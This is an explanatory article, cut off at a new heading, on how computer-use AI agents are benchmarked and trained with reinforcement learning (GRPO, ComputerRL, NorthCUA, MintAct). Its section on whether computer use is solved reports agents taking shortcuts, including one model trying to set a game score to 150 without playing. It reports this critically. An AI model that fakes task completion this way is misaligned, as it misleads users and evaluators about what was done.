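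Agents limited to screen control can score higher than 39.2%. Fu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same generic prompt, which asked for mouse and keyboard commands in Python and may have suited Opus 4.6 badly. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reported 69.2% on the same 676 tasks for a model that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its developers ran the tests themselves, on 30 physical Mac minis instead of virtual machines, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the model came within five percentage points of the best OpenClaw result without any of OpenClaw's extra tools.

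Fu and colleagues also measured consistency. In OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts but only 58.6% all four times. GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% at least once but only 38.5% all four times. The outcome therefore varied between attempts on 27% of tasks for Opus 4.6 and 44% for GPT-5.4. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight has good reason to prefer Opus 4.6, even though the two models can solve nearly the same number of tasks.

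These four attempts may have used different versions of each task. Fu and colleagues made the 676 tasks by writing four versions of each of 169 originals, with different wording, file names and dates. I infer that each attempt used a different version because all the published four-attempt percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 169. If they did, the gap between 85.2% and 58.6% reflects sensitivity to these changes as well as luck.

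An agent can earn partial credit for doing nothing, because some checkpoints only require that existing files or settings are undamaged. The InternVL models stopped after a single step in OpenClaw and completed no tasks, but they still earned 4.9% of the credit on tasks involving several applications.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

When an agent's results vary between runs, its developers can raise the score by running it several times and submitting the attempt that looks best. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this with Agent S3 in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. With GPT-5, the agent averaged 62.6% on OSWorld over ten runs, and scored 69.9% when a judge model picked one of the ten attempts at each task. A later version, in which Claude Opus 4.5 made half of the attempts, scored 72.6%, just above the human baseline.

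The judge picks one of ten attempts without seeing OSWorld's checking script. A model first compares the screenshots from before and after each action, with the click marked and the area around it enlarged, and writes down what changed. These notes become a short narrative of each attempt, and the judge reads all ten narratives together before choosing. With GPT-5 Mini, which averaged 49.8% on its own, comparing the attempts raised the score to 60.2%, while rating each one separately raised it only to 50.4%.

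A little arithmetic shows where the gain with GPT-5 came from. On 159 of the 361 tasks, or 44%, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the choice of attempt matters only there. The judge picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of them. If S is the share of tasks that the agent solved all ten times, then

69.9% = S + 0.784 × 44.0%,

which gives an S of about 35%. For single runs to average 62.6%, a randomly chosen attempt must have succeeded on about 62% of the mixed tasks. So the judge raised the success rate on those tasks from 62% to 78%, and the agent itself was no better at using a computer than before. A perfect judge would have brought the score to about 79%.

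The judge's accuracy may have been higher than 78.4%. OSWorld's scripts reject some valid solutions, and after checking the judge's apparent mistakes by hand, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues concluded that it had chosen well on 92.8% of the mixed tasks. Most of the 12 remaining mistakes came from misreading screenshots, such as missing a minus sign.

A single run cost $0.72 on average, so ten runs cost at least $7.20. That is roughly $90 for each additional task completed. Ten attempts also require ten copies of the machine in the same starting state. The relevant figure for someone who runs the agent once on an ordinary desktop is 62.6%.

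Agent S3's simpler design raised the score more than the judge did. Its predecessor, Agent S2, scored 48.8% with the same GPT-5 model. Removing a separate planning layer raised this to 57.9%, and the remaining changes, mainly a component that writes and runs code, raised it to 62.6%. The average time per task fell from about 39 minutes to 15.

Selection has less to offer when an agent's results hardly vary, as Aggarwal and colleagues found with GPT-6 Astra on short tasks.

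### When users choose the tasks

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets ordinary users set the tasks and judge the results. A user chooses a Windows or Ubuntu machine, opens whatever files or websites the task needs, and writes an instruction. Two unnamed agents then attempt it at the same time on identical machines. The user watches both, marks each result as correct or not, and votes for the better agent or for a tie. Filtering left 2,201 votes on 12 agents, most of them from 2025. About three quarters of the 1,058 participants were paid.

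The ranking comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The model assigns each agent a strength β, and the chance that agent A beats agent B is exp(β_A) / (exp(β_A) + exp(β_B)). These strengths are then converted to Elo points, as in chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the comparisons.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points, and users marked 52.0% of its results correct. CoAct-1, an agent system that writes code as well as clicking, came fifth with 41.8% correct. On OSWorld-Verified, CoAct-1 had scored about 17 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4. Only 110 votes involved CoAct-1, so its success rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points and its exact rank is uncertain. Still, a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

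Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 did well on technical jobs such as debugging but often used code for everyday tasks where clicking would have worked better. Its failures were hard for users to see because the code ran in the background. Some of its successes may have been hard to see too, which could have lost it votes.

Apart from CoAct-1's, the changes in ranking were mostly small, though Wang and colleagues call them striking. Among the five models whose OSWorld ranks they give, Sonnet 4 came first on both lists, and the main change was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 swapped places. UI-TARS-1.5 did rank higher on user tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on those that didn't, as one would expect if its training had prepared it for that kind of task.

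Users' instructions averaged only about 17 words, and many had no single right answer. The agents could ask the user questions, which the original OSWorld doesn't allow. Agents that asked once or twice won more often than those that asked more or not at all. Users also sometimes preferred an agent that failed after making sensible partial progress.

Users' judgments are less exact than a script's checks, but they are fairly consistent. When three people independently marked the same 100 attempts, their agreement on correctness was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

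### Time and cost

Testers can also get a higher score by letting the model reason for longer, but how much this helps depends on the task. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at several reasoning settings. On their 50 OSWorld tasks, it scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, although medium took twice as long and cost about twice as much. On their selection from OSWorld 2.0, going from low to medium raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added only another 0.2 points, and it took 49% more time and cost 72% more than medium. Someone who tested the model only at low effort on the short OSWorld tasks would have thought it as good as GPT-6 Astra.

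Too little reasoning can make an agent slower. When the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview went from low to medium effort, its time per short task fell from 492 seconds to 268, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, so it needed 56 steps per task instead of about 33.

Long tasks remain much more expensive than short ones. On the OSWorld 2.0 selection, Astra at high effort earned a partial score of 75.0% in about 15 minutes, for $7.39 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort cost $2.91 and scored 59.9%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cost about $0.39 at its minimal setting and scored 34.0%. (OpenAI's estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra covers a different set of tasks.)

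Agents save time by sending several actions in one response. Abhyankar and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a way to make fewer calls to large models. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per response, it took 183 seconds per short task instead of 127, with the same score. Taking fewer turns also reduces risk. *OSWorld 2.0* points out that on each turn, the interface could change before the agent acts.

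Users may not value speed as much as developers do. In Computer Agent Arena, when both agents got a task right, people didn't consistently prefer the faster one. But many participants were paid to take part, and they might be less patient with their own work.

### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

In *Computer Using AI is Solved* (September 2026), the author and consultant Leon Furze argued that computer use has, "for the most part, been solved". He was writing just after the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. His evidence is his own regular use of Claude in his browser to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration, along with some simple examples from writing the article. He doesn't claim that these agents amount to general intelligence, and he says running them directly on people's machines has caused numerous problems.

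This is good evidence that an experienced user can now get real work out of these agents. It doesn't show how often they fail, because Furze chose the tasks and didn't count his attempts. He also mainly uses Claude Code, a coding agent that he usually controls through a terminal app on his phone, so some of the usefulness he describes may have little to do with the agent's ability to operate a screen.

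Two months earlier, the company Steelman Labs had argued nearly the opposite in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). It claimed that agents mostly avoid the interface because they can't use it as well as a person can. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the site sends reservations, and submitted one directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in much the same way. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 without playing.

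Some of these shortcuts are worse than others. The hotel booking might satisfy the user, although the website's designers never meant people to book that way and something could go wrong. Changing a game score only makes it look as though the agent did the task. A script that checks only the final state might accept both.

Steelman Labs asserts that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks, but it describes only a handful and gives no count. It also cites a breakdown of agents' activity in which reading the screen and carrying out low-level actions take up most of the effort. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents mostly avoid the interface, though it fits the claim that clicking takes them a lot of effort. WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions and fine mouse control, provides better support. Steelman Labs says that people complete over 95% of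 these tasks and models far fewer. An agent that works from occasional screenshots would probably struggle with anything that moves, like the drifting pop-up in OSWorld 2.0.

The company is building a rival system with a separate fast model for motor control, so it has an interest in calling the current approach a "dead end". Results so far count against that prediction. Its article cites a best completion rate of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and Claude Opus 5 has since reached between 31% and 44%. The rise doesn't show whether newer models click better or just find better ways to avoid clicking.

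Furze and Steelman Labs are partly applying different standards. Furze asks whether agents are useful for ordinary jobs, while Steelman Labs asks whether they can use any interface that a person can. An agent could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Some models also seem to depend on shortcuts more than others. On the macOS tasks, GPT-5.4 scored only about 2 points less with screen control alone than in OpenClaw, while Opus 4.6 scored more than 34 points less. Both models are older than the ones that impressed Furze, and nobody has published the same comparison for the newer ones.

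## How does reinforcement learning teach an agent to use a computer?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights using the results of the model's own attempts at tasks. Better tools and extra attempts can also raise a score, but they leave the model unchanged. Because the model needs some successes to learn from, engineers spend much of their effort finding or creating tasks that the agent already completes some of the time.

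### A computer task as a decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. This model adds the machine's complete state, sₜ, to the loop of observations and actions. Each observation, oₜ, shows the agent only part of that state. After the agent's action, aₜ, the machine moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ, aₜ and some chance, such as whether a web page loads slowly.

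Because part of the state is hidden, the agent needs to remember what it has done. In the slide-duplication task, the screen looks much the same before and after the agent presses Ctrl+C. An agent that saw only the latest screenshot couldn't tell whether it had already copied the slides. The policy therefore depends on the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), and the agent draws its next action from π(· | hₜ).

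In the standard setup, the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0 after the last action, and no earlier step earns anything. Hu and colleagues put the typical length of an attempt at 50 to 200 steps. Training looks for the weights, θ, that maximize the expected reward, J(θ). With a single reward of 0 or 1, J(θ) is simply the agent's success rate. The direction in which to change the weights is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Âₜ ].

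The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of the action the agent took. The *advantage*, Âₜ, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula doesn't depend on how LibreOffice works, so developers can use the same method to train an agent on any software they can run and whose results they can check.

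### Why imitation isn't enough

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows almost the same formula, with an advantage of 1 for every demonstrated action. The important difference is that the histories come from a demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu, so the agent gets little practice at correcting them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that as soon as the learner makes a mistake, it may face observations unlike any in the demonstrations, and its errors compound.

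Hu and colleagues cite a standard result on how errors compound. An agent that errs with probability ε at each of H steps makes about Hε mistakes, but in the worst case the damage grows in proportion to H²ε, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps and never recovers. It spends an average of about half a step off course on a 10-step task and about 37 steps off course on a 100-step task, or roughly 70 times as many for a task ten times as long.

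Real agents do better than this worst case. They start from large general models that contain some knowledge of dialogs and menus no demonstrator opened, and demonstrations can include recoveries from errors. The developers of NorthCUA, a family of open-weight computer-use models, deliberately kept recordings in which an agent makes an error, corrects it and finishes the task (*NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026). But these recordings show only the errors of the agent that made them, and a new model has recurring errors of its own that only its own attempts can reveal.

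Imitation also tends to limit the agent to what its demonstrators can do. A model that copies another model's trajectories learns that model's unnecessary steps along with its skills, while RL can favor a shorter solution if the agent finds one.

### How GRPO compares attempts

Using the formula above requires a way to decide what counts as better than expected. An older method called PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead runs the same task G times from the same starting point and compares each attempt with the others. Researchers first used GRPO to train language models on mathematics. Hu and colleagues identify it as the dominant method for agents that learn from live attempts.

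If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose an agent tries the slide task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25. With k successes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which here is √12 / 8, or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The model writes its reasoning and actions as *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, and every token in an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt.

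Rare results get larger advantages. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each would have received only +0.38, and the one failure −2.65. But a rare success is only one attempt among eight, so the group as a whole has less effect on the model than an evenly split group would. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that with pass-or-fail rewards, the first update from a group equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for two successes in eight and 0.33 for one.

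Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by σ raises the advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. However, each simulated problem had its own single adjustable number, so practice on one problem could not affect another. The results may be quite different for an agent that uses the same weights for every task.

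GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Developers often make several updates from the same batch, and after the first update the model differs from the version that made the attempts. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its old one. With the usual limit of 0.2, making a token from a successful attempt more likely brings no further benefit once the ratio passes 1.2, and making a token from a failed attempt less likely brings none once the ratio falls below 0.8. This *clipping* keeps a few lucky attempts from having too much influence. Many versions also add a *KL penalty* for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

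### Why very hard tasks teach little

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent has used eight virtual machines and learned nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Mixed groups with 16 attempts |
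|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 1%, developers would need about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, to get one mixed group. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but a group would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of it. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the agent completes 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it completes 1% of the time.

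Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 maths problems that the model Llama 3.1 8B had tried 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. The share can be higher in computer use. In tests of Agent S3 with GPT-5, all ten attempts had the same result on 56% of OSWorld tasks. A strong agent needs harder tasks to keep learning. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results over five runs on only two of 50 short tasks, so it would learn almost nothing from a pass-or-fail reward on that set.

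This is the main reason to start with SFT. If imitation raises an agent's success rate on a task from 1% to 10%, a group of attempts becomes more than seven times as likely to include both successes and failures. NorthCUA's developers trained their models on more than 100,000 trajectories and then on about 3,000 carefully checked long ones before starting RL.

They also chose the RL tasks by trial, running the fine-tuned model at least five times on each candidate task and keeping only those with both successes and failures. This left about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. Five runs are a rough filter, because a task with a 10% success rate would show mixed results in only 41% of five-run trials, and a task with a 1% success rate in only 5%. Many difficult but possible tasks would therefore be excluded, although developers could try them again once the agent had improved.

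A fixed selection also goes out of date as the agent learns. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a modified GRPO for mathematics, introduced *dynamic sampling*. This method discards unanimous groups during training and runs more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. When the developers added it as their final change, the score on a maths competition rose from 42 to 50. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the discarded attempts still have to be run. This is a bigger drawback with virtual desktops, where an attempt may take minutes.

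Another approach is to save past successes. ARPO, an early use of GRPO for agents that operate graphical interfaces, stores successful trajectories for reuse in training, according to *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026). This lets the agent learn repeatedly from a rare success, but it still has to succeed at least once first.

### Which of a hundred steps deserves the credit?

Even a mixed group gives only a crude signal, because every step in an attempt gets the same score. If an agent opens the wrong menu, closes it and then duplicates the slides correctly, the two wasted clicks get +1.73, just like the useful steps. If it does 29 steps well and then saves the file in the wrong format, all 30 steps get −0.58. Working out which steps caused the result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

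Repetition solves this problem in principle. A useless click should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so its positive and negative advantages should roughly cancel over many attempts. But a small effect can take a very large number of attempts to detect. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it would take about 1,250 attempts with the action and 1,250 without it before the difference was even as large as the typical random variation. An action that decides the outcome shows up much sooner, so RL should learn to avoid disastrous mistakes before it learns small good habits, such as checking a file name before saving.

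GiGPO, one of several methods for assigning credit more precisely, compares steps taken from the same state. If several attempts reach the same Save As dialog, GiGPO groups the steps they take next and compares what followed from each. In *ClawGUI* (2026), replacing GRPO with GiGPO modestly raised success on a set of phone tasks, from 14.5% to 17.1%. The method depends on attempts reaching matching states, which presumably happens less often in longer tasks because the attempts diverge.

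Other methods reward progress along the way. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) gives credit for checkable intermediate results, so the agent can still learn from an attempt that finds the right file and then fails, even when every attempt in the group fails. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) uses recorded attempts and looks for the point where each failed one went wrong, so that training doesn't penalize the sensible steps before it.

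Credit can be too coarse even within a single step. A click that misses a button by three pixels gets the same zero reward as one on the wrong side of the screen. *SCA* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions of the clicks in a group containing both hits and misses to adjust the credit for each one, and reports better grounding across several kinds of professional software.

All these methods add assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent rewarded only for the final result learns slowly, but it can't get rewards for reaching milestones without finishing the task.

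### Losing the habit of exploring

RL makes successful actions more likely, so over time the agent tries fewer alternatives. Researchers measure this with *entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible choice. An agent that gives four actions equal chances has an entropy of about 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, its entropy is about 0.17. Some decline is desirable, because a skilled agent should be fairly sure what to do. *Entropy collapse* is a decline that happens before the agent has found better methods.

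Collapse also makes the zero-signal problem worse. An agent that does almost the same thing in all eight attempts will usually get the same result each time, leaving nothing to compare. An agent that always formats a spreadsheet through the menus may never discover that a keyboard shortcut would work better.

*DAPO* traces part of the problem to clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before further increases bring no benefit. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect. As a result, unlikely tokens gain probability slowly, while likely ones quickly become near certain. *DAPO* proposes *clip-higher*, which raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Growing at the maximum rate, a token would then go from 1% to 50% in about 16 rounds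 of updates instead of about 22.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that clip-higher helped preserve entropy during long training on reasoning problems. But when the developers of a desktop agent called ComputerRL raised the clipping limit, entropy declined more slowly, but the agent also improved more slowly, so they looked for another solution.

### How screenshots fill the memory

The amount a model can read at once is called its *context window*. Screenshots fill it quickly. In ComputerRL's training, the maximum prompt length was about 63,000 tokens. If each screenshot took 1,500 tokens, 42 of them would fill a window of that size, leaving no room for the agent's reasoning. Some OSWorld 2.0 workflows take hundreds of steps.

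Developers remove old screenshots to save space. ComputerRL keeps the agent's earlier reasoning, its actions and short reports of their results, but shows it only the current screen. The agent can also save text for later with an action called *quote*. NorthCUA keeps the most recent screenshots and can summarize older parts of the history. With either approach, an agent that doesn't note an account number before the screenshot is removed will have to go back and find it.

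Removing images complicates training as well. Suppose an agent reads a total from a receipt and types it into a form, and the receipt's image is later removed from the history. Training the model on the final version of the history would teach it to type a number it couldn't see. NorthCUA's developers avoid this by recording exactly what the model saw at each decision and training each response with that input. This splits a long attempt into several segments. They give every segment the advantage of the whole attempt and average the training loss over the attempt, so that an attempt doesn't count for more just because it has more segments.

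### ComputerRL as a worked case

In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) dealt with most of these problems in one system and published enough detail to show how much each stage added. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the company Z.AI and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained two models with about nine billion parameters each, one that reads the accessibility tree and one that reads screenshots. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but the results date from 2025.

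Their agent can click and type, but it can also call functions written for particular programs, such as one that changes a range of spreadsheet cells directly. A language model used example tasks to write and test 103 of these functions for six applications. At each step, the agent sees only the functions for the program in use. Adding the functions made a large difference even before any training. GPT-4o completed 11.2% of OSWorld tasks with the graphical interface alone and 26.2% with the functions added. Its success rate rose from 6.2% to 27.9% on office tasks, but only from 7.5% to 10.8% on workflow tasks, which combine several applications.

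For the SFT stage, Lai and colleagues assembled about 8,000 tasks and had several commercial models attempt them. When no model could complete a task, they picked a model at random for each step, hoping that the models' different strengths would together be enough to complete it. They kept only the successful attempts, which gave the agent about 180,000 steps to imitate.

The reinforcement learning stage used batches of 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts per batch. To run this many, the researchers built a system that can manage several thousand virtual desktops at once. Attempts vary in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive processors idle, so the system collects attempts and updates the model at the same time on separate hardware. This means some attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. The researchers keep the gap between versions small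 by limiting how many old attempts they store.

They also changed GRPO to work on individual steps. Each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt gets a reward of 1, and every other action gets 0. These rewards are then normalized using their mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group. Suppose two attempts succeed in 10 correctly formatted steps each and six fail after 30 steps each. Of the 200 steps, 20 have a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. After normalization, each successful step gets +3.0 and each failed step gets −0.33, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under ordinary GRPO. Step-level GRPO still doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because a wasted click in a successful attempt gets full credit if its format is correct. The agent also still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

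After about 180 training updates, the success rate stopped improving and entropy had fallen. Lai and colleagues then used a method they call *Entropulse*. They gathered successful attempts that the agent had already made throughout the RL run, chose some at random for each task, and used about 130,000 steps from them for another round of SFT. These attempts came from many versions of the model, so they included methods that the latest version had largely abandoned. Imitating them raised entropy again, and a second RL phase could then continue until update 360.

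To measure the stages separately, they trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tested it on OSWorld after each one.

| Stage | All tasks | Office tasks | Workflow tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 17.2% | 3.3% |
| After SFT | 31.9% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| After first RL phase | 42.0% | 46.1% | 16.1% |
| After Entropulse | 41.5% | 42.3% | 18.9% |
| After second RL phase | 45.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |

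Imitation added 16.7 points, and the later stages together added 13.9. The first RL phase added 10.1 points, Entropulse left the overall score almost unchanged, as intended, and the second RL phase added 4.3. Most categories scored about the same after the second RL phase as after the first, but workflow tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.2%.

Lai and colleagues also ran a second RL phase without Entropulse, and the agent earned lower rewards during training. This supports their claim that restoring entropy helps. But they show only training curves for that run and give no OSWorld score, so it isn't certain how much of the last gain came from Entropulse rather than from the second RL phase itself.

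ComputerRL's best model, which reads screenshots, completed 48.9% of the original OSWorld tasks and 48.0% of the corrected ones. The paper attributes a 66% relative gain to RL, which implies a score of about 29% before RL. On the original tasks, it lists 42.9% for OpenAI's best agent at the time and 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models score far higher, and the comparison was uneven even in 2025 because ComputerRL had its own library of functions.

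In a fairer test, every model had the same tools for 180 office tasks that Lai and colleagues had assembled. Their model completed 43.3% of the tasks, compared with 33.9% for OpenAI's o3 and 24.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because their model is so small, training must explain much of its lead. However, the instructions for the people who wrote its training tasks focus on documents and spreadsheets, so it had probably practised this kind of work more than its rivals.

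ComputerRL's training attempts also ended after 30 turns. Claude Opus 4.7 needed about ten times as many steps on OSWorld 2.0. In attempts that long, successes are rarer, each reward applies to about ten times as many decisions, and much more of the history has to be dropped from the context window. ComputerRL shows that RL can improve an agent on short desktop tasks, but it didn't test whether the same method would work on a job that takes a person an hour and a half.

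## How much does reinforcement learning add, and does it carry over to new software?

Two projects from 2026 compared the same model before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL), which raised scores on short desktop tasks by 2 to 6 points. Earlier training stages usually added more. It is harder to tell whether the gains from RL carry over to unfamiliar software, because developers mostly train and test their agents in the same programs.

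### NorthCUA before and after RL

The *NorthCUA Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives scores for models of three sizes after each stage of training. The first stage, which the developers call mid-training, was broad imitation of trajectories from many applications. SFT on long workflows followed, and then RL. Each model was tested before and after RL on the same tasks, with the same tools and step limits.

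| Model and stage | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary | OSWorld 2.0, partial | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (9B), after mid-training | 68.7% | 0.9% | 24.2% | 54.9% |
| Nano, after long-workflow SFT | 76.1% | 12.0% | 40.9% | 64.2% |
| Nano, after RL | 78.9% | 13.0% | 45.6% | 67.2% |
| Mini (35B), after mid-training | 68.3% | 2.8% | 25.6% | 65.4% |
| Mini, after long-workflow SFT | 83.3% | 18.5% | 46.3% | 68.0% |
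| Mini, after RL | 85.3% | 18.5% | 50.1% | 70.4% |
| Pro (397B), after mid-training | 75.8% | 9.3% | 30.6% | 69.1% |
| Pro, after long-workflow SFT | 85.9% | 27.3% | 63.6% | 69.6% |
| Pro, after RL | 88.6% | 30.6% | 66.8% | 73.9% |

(B stands for billions of parameters. WebArena-Verified has 812 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum.)

On OSWorld-Verified, RL added 2 to 3 points at every model size, while the SFT stage before it added 7 to 15. Mid-training probably added even more, roughly 14 to 27 points, based on the published scores of the Qwen3.5 models that NorthCUA started from (41.8%, 54.5% and 62.2%), although the test conditions may have differed. By this rough estimate, RL provided about a tenth of Pro's total improvement on short desktop tasks.

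RL accounted for a larger share of the improvement on websites. On WebArena-Verified, Pro gained only half a point from the long workflows and then 4.3 points from RL.

On long desktop tasks, RL mostly raised the models' partial scores. Nano went from 13 completed workflows to 14, out of 108. Mini's partial score rose by almost 4 points, but it still completed 20 workflows, so a user who needed the whole job done would have noticed little difference. Pro completed three or four more workflows after RL, whereas the earlier SFT stage had tripled its completion rate.

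Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Pro's gain on OSWorld-Verified is about ten tasks out of 361, which isn't far above the run-to-run variation that XLANG has measured. But RL raised 11 of the 12 scores in the table and lowered none. Two columns grade the same long tasks, so the 12 comparisons aren't independent, but such a consistent pattern would still be surprising if RL had no effect.

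### Larger gains for smaller models

In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained three much smaller models to operate phones, desktops and websites. They started with SFT on Qwen3-VL models, then used RL to train a separate specialist for each kind of environment. They trained the general model to imitate the specialists' successful attempts, then trained it further with RL on about 3,000 desktop tasks and 3,000 phone tasks.

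The table below compares the gains on OSWorld-Verified. The last column shows the share of the model's remaining failures that RL eliminated.

| Model | Size | RL tasks | Before RL | After RL | Gain | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Nano | 9B | About 2,000 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 2.8 points | 12% |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 35B | About 2,000 | 83.3% | 85.3% | 2.0 points | 12% |
| NorthCUA-Pro | 397B | About 2,000 | 85.9% | 88.6% | 2.7 points | 19% |
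| MintAct-2B | 2B | About 6,000 | 31.6% | 36.1% | 4.5 points | 7% |
| MintAct-4B | 4B | About 6,000 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 3.8 points | 6% |
| MintAct-8B | 8B | About 6,000 | 43.1% | 48.9% | 5.8 points | 10% |
| MintAct-8B desktop specialist | 8B | About 3,000 | 42.6% | 49.2% | 6.6 points | 11% |

The MintAct models gained more points, but NorthCUA-Pro eliminated the largest share of its failures. A model that already completes 86% of the tasks can gain at most 14 more points, and some of the tasks it still fails are probably faulty. ComputerRL's test model, which started from a much lower score, eliminated about 15% of its failures in its first RL phase. So NorthCUA's smaller point gains don't show that RL has become less effective.

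The two projects' scores aren't comparable, because MintAct's agents had only 30 steps per task and NorthCUA's had 100. NorthCUA's training rewards also came from checking scripts, while MintAct's came from a model that judged the agents' attempts. OSWorld's scripts graded the final test, so MintAct's agents must have learned more than how to get high scores from that model.

### Why a late gain can look small

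The "SFT" and "RL" stages are more alike than their names suggest. Training an agent to imitate only its own successful attempts is already a simple form of RL, because it amounts to an RL update with an advantage of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. GRPO also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely, and it keeps collecting new attempts as the agent changes. If an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts, GRPO uses all eight, while filtered imitation uses only the two successes.

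NorthCUA's two supervised stages also used filtered attempts. An evaluating model selected the successful attempts for the first stage, and scripts checked the final results for the second. RL came last, after the agent had already learned the easier lessons from successful attempts.

An agent can also learn from another agent's trial and error. MintAct's desktop demonstrations came from EvoCUA-32B, which had been trained in a loop of generated tasks, attempts and automatic checks. Some of the gain that Apple credits to SFT may therefore have come from EvoCUA's earlier practice. EvoCUA's 8B version scores 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 42.6% for MintAct-8B after SFT and 48.9% after all its training, but these scores don't show how much each stage contributed. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 had already combined staged training with learning from live interaction in 2025.

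MintAct directly tests how much of an RL gain imitation can pass on. On Weblica, a benchmark of web tasks, the general 8B model scored 57.5% after SFT, and the web specialist reached 77.1% through RL. After imitating the specialists' successes, the general model scored 72.8%. It gained more than three quarters as much as the web specialist had, without any RL of its own. Measuring only the final RL stage would leave out this improvement.

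Imitation hardly worked on the desktop. The specialist had gained 6.6 points from RL, but imitating its successes gave the general model only half a point. Gao and colleagues say the combined model matches each specialist in its own domain, but its 43.1% on OSWorld-Verified is well short of the desktop specialist's 49.2%. They used about 21,000 desktop trajectories and only 7,000 from the web, so a shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the reason. Perhaps the desktop specialist had mainly learned to avoid certain mistakes, which a collection of successful attempts would show only indirectly. The final RL stage then recovered almost all of the difference.

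### What the agent learns

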